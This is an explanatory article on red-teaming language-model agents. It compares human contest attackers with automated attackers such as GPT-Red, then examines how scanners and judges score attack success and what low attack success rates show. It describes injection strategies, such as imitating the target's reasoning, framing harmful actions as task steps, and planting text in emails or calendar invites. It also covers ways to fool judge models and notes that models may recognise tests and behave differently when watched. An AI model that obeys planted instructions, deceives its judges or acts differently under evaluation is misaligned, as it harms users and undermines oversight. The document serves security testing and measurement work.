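Wallace and colleagues also ran ordinary GPT-5.5 in the same scenarios. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without testing it on GPT-5.1, it roughly matched the human average. It did much better when it could query GPT-5.1, see the results and revise. Since the attacker model was the same in both conditions, the improvement is the clearest evidence that access to the target explains a good part of the automated attackers' lead.

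At the same number of queries, GPT-Red had an even higher success rate than GPT-5.5, and it also tended to use more queries. So practice during the test and earlier training as an attacker both seem to matter.

Contestants could also see the agent's response and try again, but GPT-Red could get more feedback from each query, including word probabilities and comments from judge models. The contest didn't provide this extra feedback, and a person would have needed much longer to use that much of it.

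The choice of target also helped GPT-Red. It had trained against several later GPT models, and attacks from its training worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. Nasr and colleagues' search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to attack models of roughly the same generation, most of which had added defences.

Better attacker models probably also explain a large part of the difference, since GPT-5.5 could match the average human attack without any practice on the target. But we can't tell how large a part from the two comparisons, because the targets, scenarios and scoring also changed. Running GPT-Red on Nasr and colleagues' 29 scenarios would help to settle this, as would giving experienced testers the same access to GPT-5.1 that GPT-Red had.

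### Do they find the same kinds of attack?

Human testers and automated attackers have found some of the same strategies. An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, which Wallace and colleagues considered new at the time. Participants in the Arena contest used the same idea in 13,878 attempts, with a success rate of 4.3%, the highest of the strategies the organisers identified. Both kinds of attacker also presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task.

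But a program can miss a simple attack that a person happens to try. In LLMail-Inject, someone submitted the contest website's own description of a level as an email. The description gave the situation and the attacker's goal but didn't tell the assistant to do anything. It still worked against one of the levels that used the weaker model. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that most earlier research had assumed an injection would be an explicit instruction.

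One person's attack can also work across many scenarios and models. A single Arena participant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. People also carry what they learn from one scenario to the next. In LLMail-Inject, teams that beat Microsoft's Prompt Shield detector averaged 157 attempts before their first success on the easiest mailbox set-up, and around 50 on each of the other three. Nasr and colleagues' automated search started over in every scenario, although newer automated attackers can reuse what they learn in one scenario in others.

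Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. Neither comparison tests this ability, because the organisers chose the scenario, the attacker's goal and the place for the planted text. Someone testing the email assistant without those limits might notice that it also reads calendar invitations, and attack it through those. An attacker that could edit only the body of an email would never find that weakness, however many queries it had.

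### Keeping people in the tests

Skilled human testers are becoming harder to find. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer in the company's original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. In the first contest, in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he says it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep it active.

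This fits the forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve. But Fredrikson attributes the smaller pool partly to the work of setting up an attack, which better tools and training could make easier. He thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could still become fairly competent without years of experience.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with IPI Black, a contest that offered $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the amount in the 2025 contest. It released new scenarios each week until November 2. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. The public contest used models with guardrails, though vetted testers sometimes get models without them in private contests. Kahn's article was published on the day of the launch, so it doesn't include results.

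Gray Swan's rules on automation have changed in emphasis. In 2025, they banned automated tools and scripts and required participants to write every attack by hand. The relaunched Arena requires a person to operate each agent under test, and bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. As more people use AI to help write attacks, "human" results will become harder to interpret unless organisers record how much AI help each participant had.

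Contests like these help find weaknesses that a developer's own attacker has missed. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that the number of successful attacks in the 2025 contest kept rising at a roughly constant rate. Some of those attacks reused the same ideas, so the count doesn't show how many new weaknesses people were finding, but it does suggest that they could have produced more successful attacks if the contest had run longer than three weeks.

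Automated attackers are better suited to testing every new version of a model. They can put the same effort into each scenario and produce far more attacks for training than people can. People are more useful for questioning the test's assumptions, such as where an attacker could plant text or what an attack should look like.

Human testers and automated attackers can also work together. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red follows general guidance about strategy well, so a tester could supply an unusual idea and let the program try it in hundreds of scenarios. One of the leading LLMail-Inject teams did something similar on a small scale when it wrote a template and had a language model generate variations. Nasr and colleagues recommend that AI companies keep using human testers and tell them about every defence in the system, which the researchers did not do in their own contest.

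## How does a scanner decide that an attack succeeded?

Human testers and automated attackers both depend on a judge to decide which attacks worked. The judge matters most in a scanner, a tool that sends many attacks to a target, scores the replies and reports success rates, because people may never read the replies. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that reported many successful jailbreaks. When they read the replies, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The tool's judge had searched for that phrase and counted each match as a success.

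### Kinds of judge

The simplest judges search for words or patterns. Some look for phrases typical of refusals and count any reply without one as a success. Others look for signs of compliance, such as the first line of a numbered list. These judges take little compute and always give the same verdict on the same text, but they make mistakes when a refusal is worded unexpectedly or a harmless answer is written as a list.

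A model can also judge whether an attack succeeded. It may be a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, or a general-purpose language model given a rubric, a written description of what counts as success. It can recognise an unusual refusal, but its verdicts depend on its training and the wording of any rubric.

People can also label the replies, and their labels are usually the standard for testing other judges. But human labeling is slow and expensive, and labelers don't always agree.

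The last kind of judge is a program that checks what the target did rather than what it wrote, for example whether the email assistant sent the stranger a message.

The scanner garak uses a mixture of judges, which it calls detectors. Garak's *FAQ* says that its results don't have scientific validity and that users can't meaningfully compare scores from different tests.

### Judging actions and judging text

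Program checks suit prompt injection because the attacker usually wants a specific action. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injections, defines success through true-or-false checks, joined by AND and OR, on the agent's tool calls and the emails it sent. An attack on the email assistant might count as successful only if the assistant sent an email AND the recipient was the stranger AND the bank statements were attached. Such checks cannot establish whether a page of chemistry would help someone make a weapon.

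Some injections also have goals that involve free text, such as a misleading summary. For these, the benchmark extracts the relevant passage, prompts Claude Sonnet 4 three times with a yes-or-no question about it, and takes the majority answer. The model receives only that passage, so an injection elsewhere in the record can't influence it.

An exact check can still give a misleading result. In AgentDojo, an attack counts as failed if the agent tries to obey the attacker but transfers money to the wrong account. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore adds a relaxed count that includes attempts with wrong or incomplete details, which is closer to how often the agent was fooled. The strict count is closer to the damage done.

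The same study shows that attacks can fail for reasons other than the model's resistance. With the default instructions, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but in the logs the agent often put off financial actions because it lacked some details. The researchers then told it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification, so that a failed attack would be better evidence of resistance.

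An agent can also pass the attacker's request on to the user and offer to carry it out. The InjecAgent benchmark doesn't count this as a success, because its rule requires a call to the attacker's chosen tool. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that a model judge flagged some of these replies. Neither verdict is clearly wrong, since the agent has taken no harmful action but has treated the attacker's instruction as something the user might want.

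*LivePI* (2026) judges separately whether the agent took steps towards the attacker's goal and whether it achieved that goal. Its judge, GPT-5.3, receives the full record of the run and any evidence that programs have collected from the environment. By contrast, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of the five benchmarks it examined rely mainly on a single yes-or-no criterion.

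Program checks can also break. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran on AgentDojo, the automatic scoring sometimes failed, and human judges had to rule on participants' appeals.

### One set of replies, two success rates

Suppose a scanner makes 100 attempts to get a scam email from a chatbot. Judge A counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Judge B is a language model whose rubric requires a usable scam email. Their verdicts on the same replies might look like this:

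| | B: success | B: failure |
|---|---|---|
| A: success | 10 | 20 |
| A: failure | 4 | 66 |

Judge A gives an ASR of 30% and judge B gives 14%. The 20 replies that only A counted as successes might include jokes and changes of subject, while the 4 that only B counted might open with an apology and then supply the email anyway.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measure this kind of conflict with a disagreement rate:

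D = (1/N) Σ 1[E₁(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≠ E₂(xᵢ, yᵢ)],

where xᵢ is an attack, yᵢ is the target's reply, and E₁ and E₂ are the two judges' verdicts. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the verdicts differ and 0 when they match. In the example, D is 24/100, or 0.24.

The two ASRs differ by only 16 percentage points because disagreements in opposite directions cancel (20 − 4 = 16). Two judges can even report the same ASR while disagreeing about which attacks worked. If each judge here had counted as successes 20 replies that the other rejected, both would have reported 30%, with D at 0.40.

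### How reliable are garak's judges?

Erez and colleagues at Fujitsu ran 25 of garak's attack categories against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and GPT-5 mini. They scanned each target three times and report 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies. That figure is probably a rounded maximum, since 25 categories of up to 100 prompts over nine scans would give 22,500. The appendix, however, mentions a limit of 1,800 per scan, which would give at most 16,200. The targets ran with randomness set to zero, so the repeated scans probably added little new evidence.

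82% of garak's built-in judges follow fixed rules. Erez and colleagues compared the default judges with Grok 4.1, which scored the same replies using a general rubric. D was above 0.05 in 22 of the 25 categories and above 0.50 in six. It ranged from 0.013 for Continuation to 0.97 for Misleading.

Two judges that scored by coin toss would disagree about half the time, so careless scoring can't explain a disagreement rate of 0.97. The judges must have used nearly opposite definitions of success, or one of them had its labels reversed.

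To find out which judge was better, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, score the replies in the 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. They call agreement with GPT-5.2 "accuracy". On that measure, garak's judges averaged 72% and Grok 89%. The table shows some of the categories, using garak's names.

| Category | garak's judge agrees with GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 agrees with GPT-5.2 |
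|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| DAN | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 22 | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The first three rows account for about 60% of the improvement. Without them, the averages would be 81% for garak and 88% for Grok, so the problem comes more from a few badly broken judges than from a general weakness of rules. Garak's own judge did better than Grok in four categories.

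Replacing every judge with Grok added $5.25 to a scan that otherwise cost between $14 and $15. Replacing only the 17 judges where the switch would help most gave a slightly higher average (89.9%) than replacing them all. A majority vote among three language models reached 88.1%, which was no better than Grok alone.

### Checking the reference labels

These percentages mean little if GPT-5.2 is often wrong, so the paper's first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 186 (93%). In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had recorded a success that the author rejected.

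This supports the main result. If GPT-5.2 disagrees with a person on 7% of replies and Grok disagrees with GPT-5.2 on 11%, Grok must disagree with the person on between 4% and 18%. For garak's judges, the same calculation gives 21% to 35%. The ranges don't overlap, so even in the worst case Grok would on average agree with the person more often than garak's judges would, provided the 7% holds across all the replies.

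The check is too small to support conclusions about single categories, because its 200 replies average only eight for each of the 25 categories. Four of GPT-5.2's errors came from one category, Encoding. One person, who helped design the study, labelled the replies, and someone uninvolved might have labelled the ambiguous ones differently.

The paper's abstract also says that success rates can vary by up to 33 points either way depending on the judge. This margin is the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, applied to both sides of Grok's ASR. It is the largest shift that could occur if every disagreement went the same way, and the researchers didn't observe a change of that size in both directions. The same method would give judge B in the scam email example an ASR of 14% plus or minus 24 points, although switching to judge A raised it by only 16 points. The published agreement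 rates imply a margin of about 40 points for the Topic category, so it's unclear why the abstract gives 33 as the maximum.

Garak now gives users some of this information. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes reports that list each detector's precision (the share of flagged replies that are real successes) and recall (the share of real successes that it flags).

### What do researchers count as success?

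Judges disagree partly because researchers often don't define what they are looking for. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only 5 developed their own definition of harm, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judge model, and 23 gave none. To judge success, 39 papers used trained classifiers, 35 used language-model judges, 14 searched for refusal phrases and 13 used human labels, with some papers using more than one method.

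Wan and colleagues tested eight of these judges on the same replies. They used GCG to attack two small Llama models with 520 harmful requests each, which gave 1,040 replies. The first author labelled every reply using a written guideline and found that 48 attacks (4.6%) had succeeded.

All eight judges rejected 918 of the replies and accepted 10. They split over the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes. The judges therefore agreed about most of the failures and disagreed about most of the replies that determine the ASR. The errors published for four of them give these results:

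| Judge | ASR | Successes found, out of 48 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.5% | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier | 6.3% | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 3.2% | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation, a content filter | 5.6% | 13 | 45 | 22% |

When few attacks succeed, neither ASR nor accuracy shows whether a judge works. OpenAI Moderation missed 35 of the 48 successes, yet its ASR was only one point above the human figure because its false alarms offset the misses. Its accuracy was 92%, but a judge that labeled every attack a failure would have scored 95%.

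GPT-4o matched the human labels most closely when given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Its agreement score was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI Moderation scored 0.21.

The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. According to the human labels, the attacks succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a difference that could easily be chance. HarmBench's classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The classifier missed many of Llama 3's replies to requests for misinformation, and OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals, mostly about bombs and other weapons.

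*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing the judge caused a larger reversal in two models' ranking. A rule-based judge put the success rate of one jailbreak at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Some of these conflicts are about definitions. Asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story as violent, while HarmBench's classifier treated it as a parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish between doing what a request asks and producing something that could cause harm. They counted instructions for a weapon as a success even if the instructions wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm. Another careful researcher might have chosen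 different criteria, and because the study had only one annotator, it can't show how much the labels would have changed.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the score threshold. When one judge rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

Large differences between attacks are safer to report. Wan and colleagues also tried an attack that alters the target model itself, and every judge rated it more successful than GCG, by 58 to 91 points depending on the judge and the model.

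### Why false alarms swamp rare successes

A judge that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the successes it reports. Let π be the share of attempts that really succeed, η the share of those successes that the judge flags, and φ the share of failed attempts that it flags by mistake. Then

precision = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ).

Noumi and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 attempts, of which 50 really succeed:

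1. The judge flags 90% of the 50 successes, which is 45.
2. It also flags 30% of the 950 failures, which is 285.
3. The scanner reports 330 successes, of which 45, or 14%, are genuine.

In an example from Noumi and colleagues, the reported attack success rate (ASR) is 33% and the true rate is 5%. They chose the error rates behind this example rather than measuring them. In Wan and colleagues' data, searching for refusal phrases misclassified only 2.7% of failed attacks as successes. But failures outnumbered successes by about 20 to 1, so 40% of the reported successes were false.

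The same judge becomes less precise as successful attacks become rarer. If only 0.5% of attacks succeeded, its precision would fall from 60% to about 14%. A judge that is good enough for one model may therefore be nearly useless for a safer one.

Noumi and colleagues recommend passing the flagged replies to a second judge. If that judge confirms 85% of the real successes and 10% of the false alarms, about 38 successes and 28 false alarms remain, and precision rises from 14% to 57%. This works only if the two judges make different mistakes, and two prompts to the same model will tend to fail on the same replies. They acknowledge that their own security platform doesn't yet use a separate model as its second judge.

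*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that a good second judge may be hard to find. People labelled 6,642 replies that one model judge had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) The labellers counted even partial help with heavy caveats as harmful, so a stricter definition would have left fewer.

Four other judges then scored 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. Their average accuracy was 53% according to one part of the paper and 57% according to another, while guessing would give 50%. A second judge that was right 57% of the time on both harmful and harmless replies would raise the precision in Noumi and colleagues' example from 14% to only 17%.

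The paper's sample contained only replies that one judge had already misjudged or flagged, so its finding is narrower than the title's general claim about judges. Most replies are easier to judge. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, all eight judges agreed on 928 of 1,040. The two studies are consistent if judges handle obvious refusals well but do little better than chance on doubtful replies.

Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. An attack called Best-of-N can try up to 10,000 variations of a request and usually counts as successful if the judge flags any of the replies. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one failed reply in 1,000. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

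1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰,

or more than 99.99%, even if the target never gives a harmful answer. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision. That correction removes false alarms without adding the successes the judge missed, because people never labelled the replies it had passed as safe.

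The researchers also advise testers to collect several flagged replies for each request rather than stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged replies are real successes, a set of five has a 71% chance of containing at least one. The true chance is probably lower, because a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request is likely to misclassify similar ones.

### Replies the judge can't score

A judge can't score an attempt if the call to the target fails, the provider blocks the reply, or the reply is in a format the judge can't read. Noumi and colleagues say that most tools record such attempts as failed attacks, and they confirmed this in Microsoft's PyRIT. In a related mistake, Erdem's test program recorded service errors as refusals.

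Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge can't score 20 of those successes and 30 of the failures. Even if the judge makes no other mistakes, a tool that counts unscorable replies as failures will report 30 successes, or 3.0% instead of 5.0%. Leaving those replies out raises the rate only to 3.2% (30 of 950). An honest report would list 50 replies as unscored and give the true rate as between 3.0% and 8.0%.

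Noumi and colleagues expect successful attacks to produce more unscorable replies than failed ones do, since a provider is more likely to block a harmful reply than a polite refusal. They don't measure this, but if they are right, the unscorable replies would include some of the model's most serious failures. Their remedy is to report "unscorable" as a third outcome.

Program checks can introduce the same bias. *Beyond Instruction Override* counts a check as false if it runs into an error, so a software fault can cause a successful attack to be recorded as a failure.

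When a firm tests its finished email assistant, an attack has failed if a filter stops the reply before it reaches anyone. The blocked reply is missing data only if the tester wants to know what the model would have done without the filter.

### Attacks that exploit the judge

The errors described so far are accidental, but an adaptive attacker may learn to cause them. Nasr and colleagues warn that model judges are vulnerable to the same kinds of attack as the models they score. When their reinforcement-learning attacker targeted RPO and Circuit Breakers, part of its reward came from HarmBench's classifier. The attacker could therefore have earned reward by eliciting replies that the classifier misclassified, which is one reason the researchers checked its successes by hand.

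*A Coin Flip for Safety* looked for signs that attacks exploit judges' errors, using an extended version of GCG that guides its search with a judge's verdicts. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a different judge scored 0.48 at ranking harmful replies against harmless ones for this attack and 0.64 for ordinary GCG, where 0.5 is chance. This would be expected if the search had found replies that confuse judges. But when the researchers followed several attacks from start to finish, neither the human ratings nor the judges' scores rose consistently. An attack that was exploiting its judge's errors should have raised the judge's scores while the human ratings stayed flat, so the evidence for such exploitation is weaker than the evidence for ordinary false alarms.

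The target's reply can also contain an instruction addressed to the judge. AgentDojo avoids this risk by using program checks. Noumi and colleagues advise testers to mark the reply clearly as data, but the results for Spotlighting suggest that marking text gives limited protection.

Some replies mislead judges without containing any instructions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a study in which models answered harmful requests with text that sounded dangerous but was deliberately deceptive. Safety classifiers counted these replies as harmful, which makes a target look more vulnerable than it is. In another study it cites, adding an apology to the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, so an apology followed by real help could make a target look safer than it is.

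A tester can reduce these risks by scoring the final attacks with a judge that wasn't used in the search, and by having people read a sample of the replies. The sample should include some replies that the judge marked as failures, because reading only the reported successes will catch false alarms but not attacks that the judge missed.

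## What does a low attack success rate show?

Suppose a scanner makes 100 attacks on the email assistant, and people read every reply and confirm that none worked. The firm can conclude that similar attacks probably succeed no more than about 3% of the time. But at 3%, an attacker needs only 23 independent tries to have an even chance of success. The firm has also learned very little about other kinds of attacks.

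### What a clean run rules out

The 3% comes from a short calculation. If each attack has a probability p of working and the attacks are independent, the chance that N in a row all fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 3% and N at 100, this is just under 5%. A tester who wants 95% confidence rules out every rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/N),

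which is close to 3/N unless N is small.

| Attacks, none successful | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, applies a stricter version of this calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to unanimous votes. The interval splits the 5% between its upper and lower ends, so 100 failed attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 3.6%. By that standard, at least six unanimous votes are needed to show that the vote would go the same way more than half the time.

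If N test attacks all fail, that is weak evidence that the next N will all fail too. If the true success rate is p_max, the chance of a second clean run is again only 5%, so the attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success. A clean test of 100 attacks therefore gives little assurance to a firm that expects 10,000 a year.

The number of scenarios can matter more than the number of attacks. Suppose the 100 attacks were 10 tries at each of 10 scenarios. If the assistant is either vulnerable in a scenario or not, the last nine tries in each add no information, and the firm has effectively run only 10 tests. Up to 26% of similar scenarios could then be vulnerable.

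The Decoder reported no successful attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those were a random sample of the scenarios users encounter, the same attacker could still succeed in up to 2.3% of the scenarios users encounter. They probably weren't, since someone had to think of each one.

Mistakes elsewhere in the test weaken the result further. If the attacker model refused to write 25 of the 100 attacks, the limit rises from 3.0% to 3.9%. If instead the judge finds only 13 of every 48 real successes, as OpenAI's content filter did in Wan and colleagues' experiment, the limit rises from 3.0% to about 11%.

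### From one try to a thousand

Suppose the scanner finds a few successes, at a rate of 0.5% per attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the success rate per attempt. At 0.5%, that chance is 5% after 10 attempts, 39% after 100 and 99% after 1,000.

Whether the firm should worry more about the 0.5% or the 99% depends on the attacker. A spammer who sends one email to each of 100,000 assistants cares about the success rate per attempt. At 0.5%, the spammer can expect 500 successes, even if the outcomes aren't independent. Someone who wants one particular person's bank statements cares more about the 99% chance of eventually getting through.

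Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. For example, each attempt might work 10% of the time in five of 100 scenarios and never work in the other 95. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.5%. But after 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the five weak ones and failed in the rest, so the success rate per scenario is 5%, not the 39% given by the formula.

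Putting the average success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ overstates the chance of at least one success in N attempts whenever scenarios differ in p. The formula climbs steeply at first as p rises and then flattens, so a few scenarios with a very high p can't make up for many with a low one. Learning from failed attempts works in the other direction, because it makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

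Three published tests suggest that the differences between scenarios usually matter more. In the first, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tested whether attackers could hijack agents through indirect injections. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI repeated its attacks, according to the software company Weights & Biases. In the second, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The third is Claude Opus 4.5's result in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, where each pairing of model and scenario would have received about 510 attempts if contestants had spread them evenly.

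| Test | Success per attempt | Tries per scenario | Formula's prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's hijacking tests | 57% | At least 2 | At least 82% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan contest | 0.5% | About 510 | 92% | 35% |

If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 would have exceeded 78% after eight attempts. But some scenarios seem to have withstood 200. The contest figure is a rougher estimate, because contestants didn't spread their attempts evenly and may have given up early on scenarios that looked hopeless.

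Testers can't calculate the success rate per scenario from the rate per attempt, or the reverse. They have to measure both, preferably with several limits on the number of attempts, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6. In all three tests, repeated attempts raised the success rate a great deal, so a developer who allowed one try per scenario would have missed many of the weaknesses.

An average can also hide which attacks succeed. Weights & Biases notes that in CAISI's tests, attacks that made the agent run a malicious script succeeded far more often than some attacks with milder consequences, such as sending a harmless email. A 0.5% average would be much worse for the email assistant's owner if every success leaked a bank statement than if every success added an unwanted calendar entry.

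### Attacks that the test left out

Calculations of this kind don't cover attacks that the tester didn't try. If a scanner sends 1,000 variations of one idea, the results are good evidence about that idea. Trained attackers can have the same limitation, because they tend to concentrate on a few ideas as they improve.

CAISI ran into this problem with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The new version resisted the attacks from earlier tests much better than the old one had. CAISI then held a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to develop attacks specifically for the new version, and the measured success rate rose dramatically. The first result was accurate for the old attacks, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a measure of how hard the new model was to hijack.

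Tests can also leave out entire kinds of attacker goal. Geng and colleagues criticise many benchmarks for planting instructions unrelated to the surrounding document, such as a demand to name the world's longest river. They used more plausible goals, including phishing links, advertisements, and false notices that the user's subscription has expired or a server has failed. Defences that did well on some tasks often did badly on others.

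Prompt injection has proved especially hard to defend against when a user asks a question about a document in which the attacker has planted a false answer. The attacker's goal is then the same kind of task as the user's, and the attack is ordinary disinformation, so a defence that looks for instructions unrelated to the task has nothing to detect. Such a defence could still get a perfect score on a benchmark made up of off-topic demands.

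OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own tests for misaligned behaviour in a note added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The note concerns how the model behaves without an attacker. Inferring reliability from an absence of observed failures is even weaker when there is an attacker, because attackers look for settings that nobody tested.

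A test can also differ from real use because the target may recognise that it is being tested. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found its latest flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a target is more careful when it suspects a test, attacks would succeed less often in the laboratory than in a user's mailbox. It isn't clear whether this happens with prompt injections, but many test scenarios look artificial, and a planted email from an obviously invented company might let the target recognise the test.

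### When can two success rates be compared?

Developers often use a low attack success rate to claim that one model is safer than another, such as its predecessor. The comparison can be invalid even when both rates are correct.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. It also found that changing only the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the order of two attacks. In a hypothetical example, attack A has a 10% chance of working each time it is tried on any request, while attack B always works on 20% of requests and never on the rest. B ranks higher with one attempt per request, but with ten independent attempts A succeeds on about 65% of requests and B still succeeds on 20%.

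| Tries per request | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |

B looks twice as good as A after one try, but A looks three times as good as B after ten. The same reversal can happen between two targets. A model that fails occasionally on every scenario will do well in a test with one try per scenario, but with many tries it will do worse than a model that fails consistently on only a few.

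*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* leaves open what the extra successes at larger sampling budgets mean, so the largest budget is not necessarily the most realistic. The target may have a small but real tendency to comply, which more samples bring out, or more samples may just produce more incoherent replies that happen to get past the judge. A tester can look into this by having people read the successes that appeared only after many tries.

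*Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that even with a perfect judge, the requests in a test may differ from the requests the tester cares about. One example is a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, which reported that attacks involving political activities succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy prohibited such activities. The paper calls this conclusion misleading because the requests didn't properly represent violations of the policy. It quotes one supposedly harmful request that asks how adult websites' subscriptions work, which a model can answer without failing.

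Harmless requests raise a test's attack success rate. If a test consists mostly of blatant requests that every recent model refuses, a low rate is little evidence about the target. When two developers each write their own set of requests, the difference between their results could come entirely from the requests they chose.

Two rates are therefore comparable if they use the same goals, budget, unit and judge, and if each target faces an equally determined attacker. A fair test gives the attacker the same resources to search for attacks on each target, rather than using identical attacks on both. CAISI's experience with Claude shows that replaying old attacks favours the newer model.

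Chance is a simpler problem, but people overlook it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 3.77% of indirect injections, and its sister models Terra and Luna failed against 3.32% and 2.94%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Its failure rate was therefore 2.87%, about a quarter lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

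A difference that size could easily be luck if each model faced 1,000 independent attempts, but almost certainly not if each faced 10,000. The three versions of GPT-5.6 also differ from one another by nearly as much as the two generations of Sol do. If OpenAI changed the attacks between August and October, the comparison would mix the effect of changing the attacks with the effect of changing the model.

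### Figures from recent models

Most developers publish their results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its safety tests. The table shows figures from these cards as other outlets reported them, plus one result from the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The Claude Fable 5 figure comes from Digital Applied's (2026) review of that model's card. A dash means the detail doesn't appear with the figure.

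| Target and test | Attacker | Tries per scenario | Success rate | Unit | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | – | 200 | 0% | – | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | – | 1 | 17.8% | Attempt | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | – | 200 | 78.6% | Scenario | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | – | 200 | 57.1% | Scenario | On |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | Adaptive | 200 | 0.41% | Probably attempt | – |
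| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | GPT-Red | – | 0.05% | Attempt | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect | – | – | 3.77% | Attempt | – |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct | – | – | 0.01% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect | – | – | 2.87% | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, indirect | 16 agents using Gemini 4 Argon | 320 queries | 34% | Scenario | Off |

There is no column for the judge because none of the press reports mentions one next to its figure.

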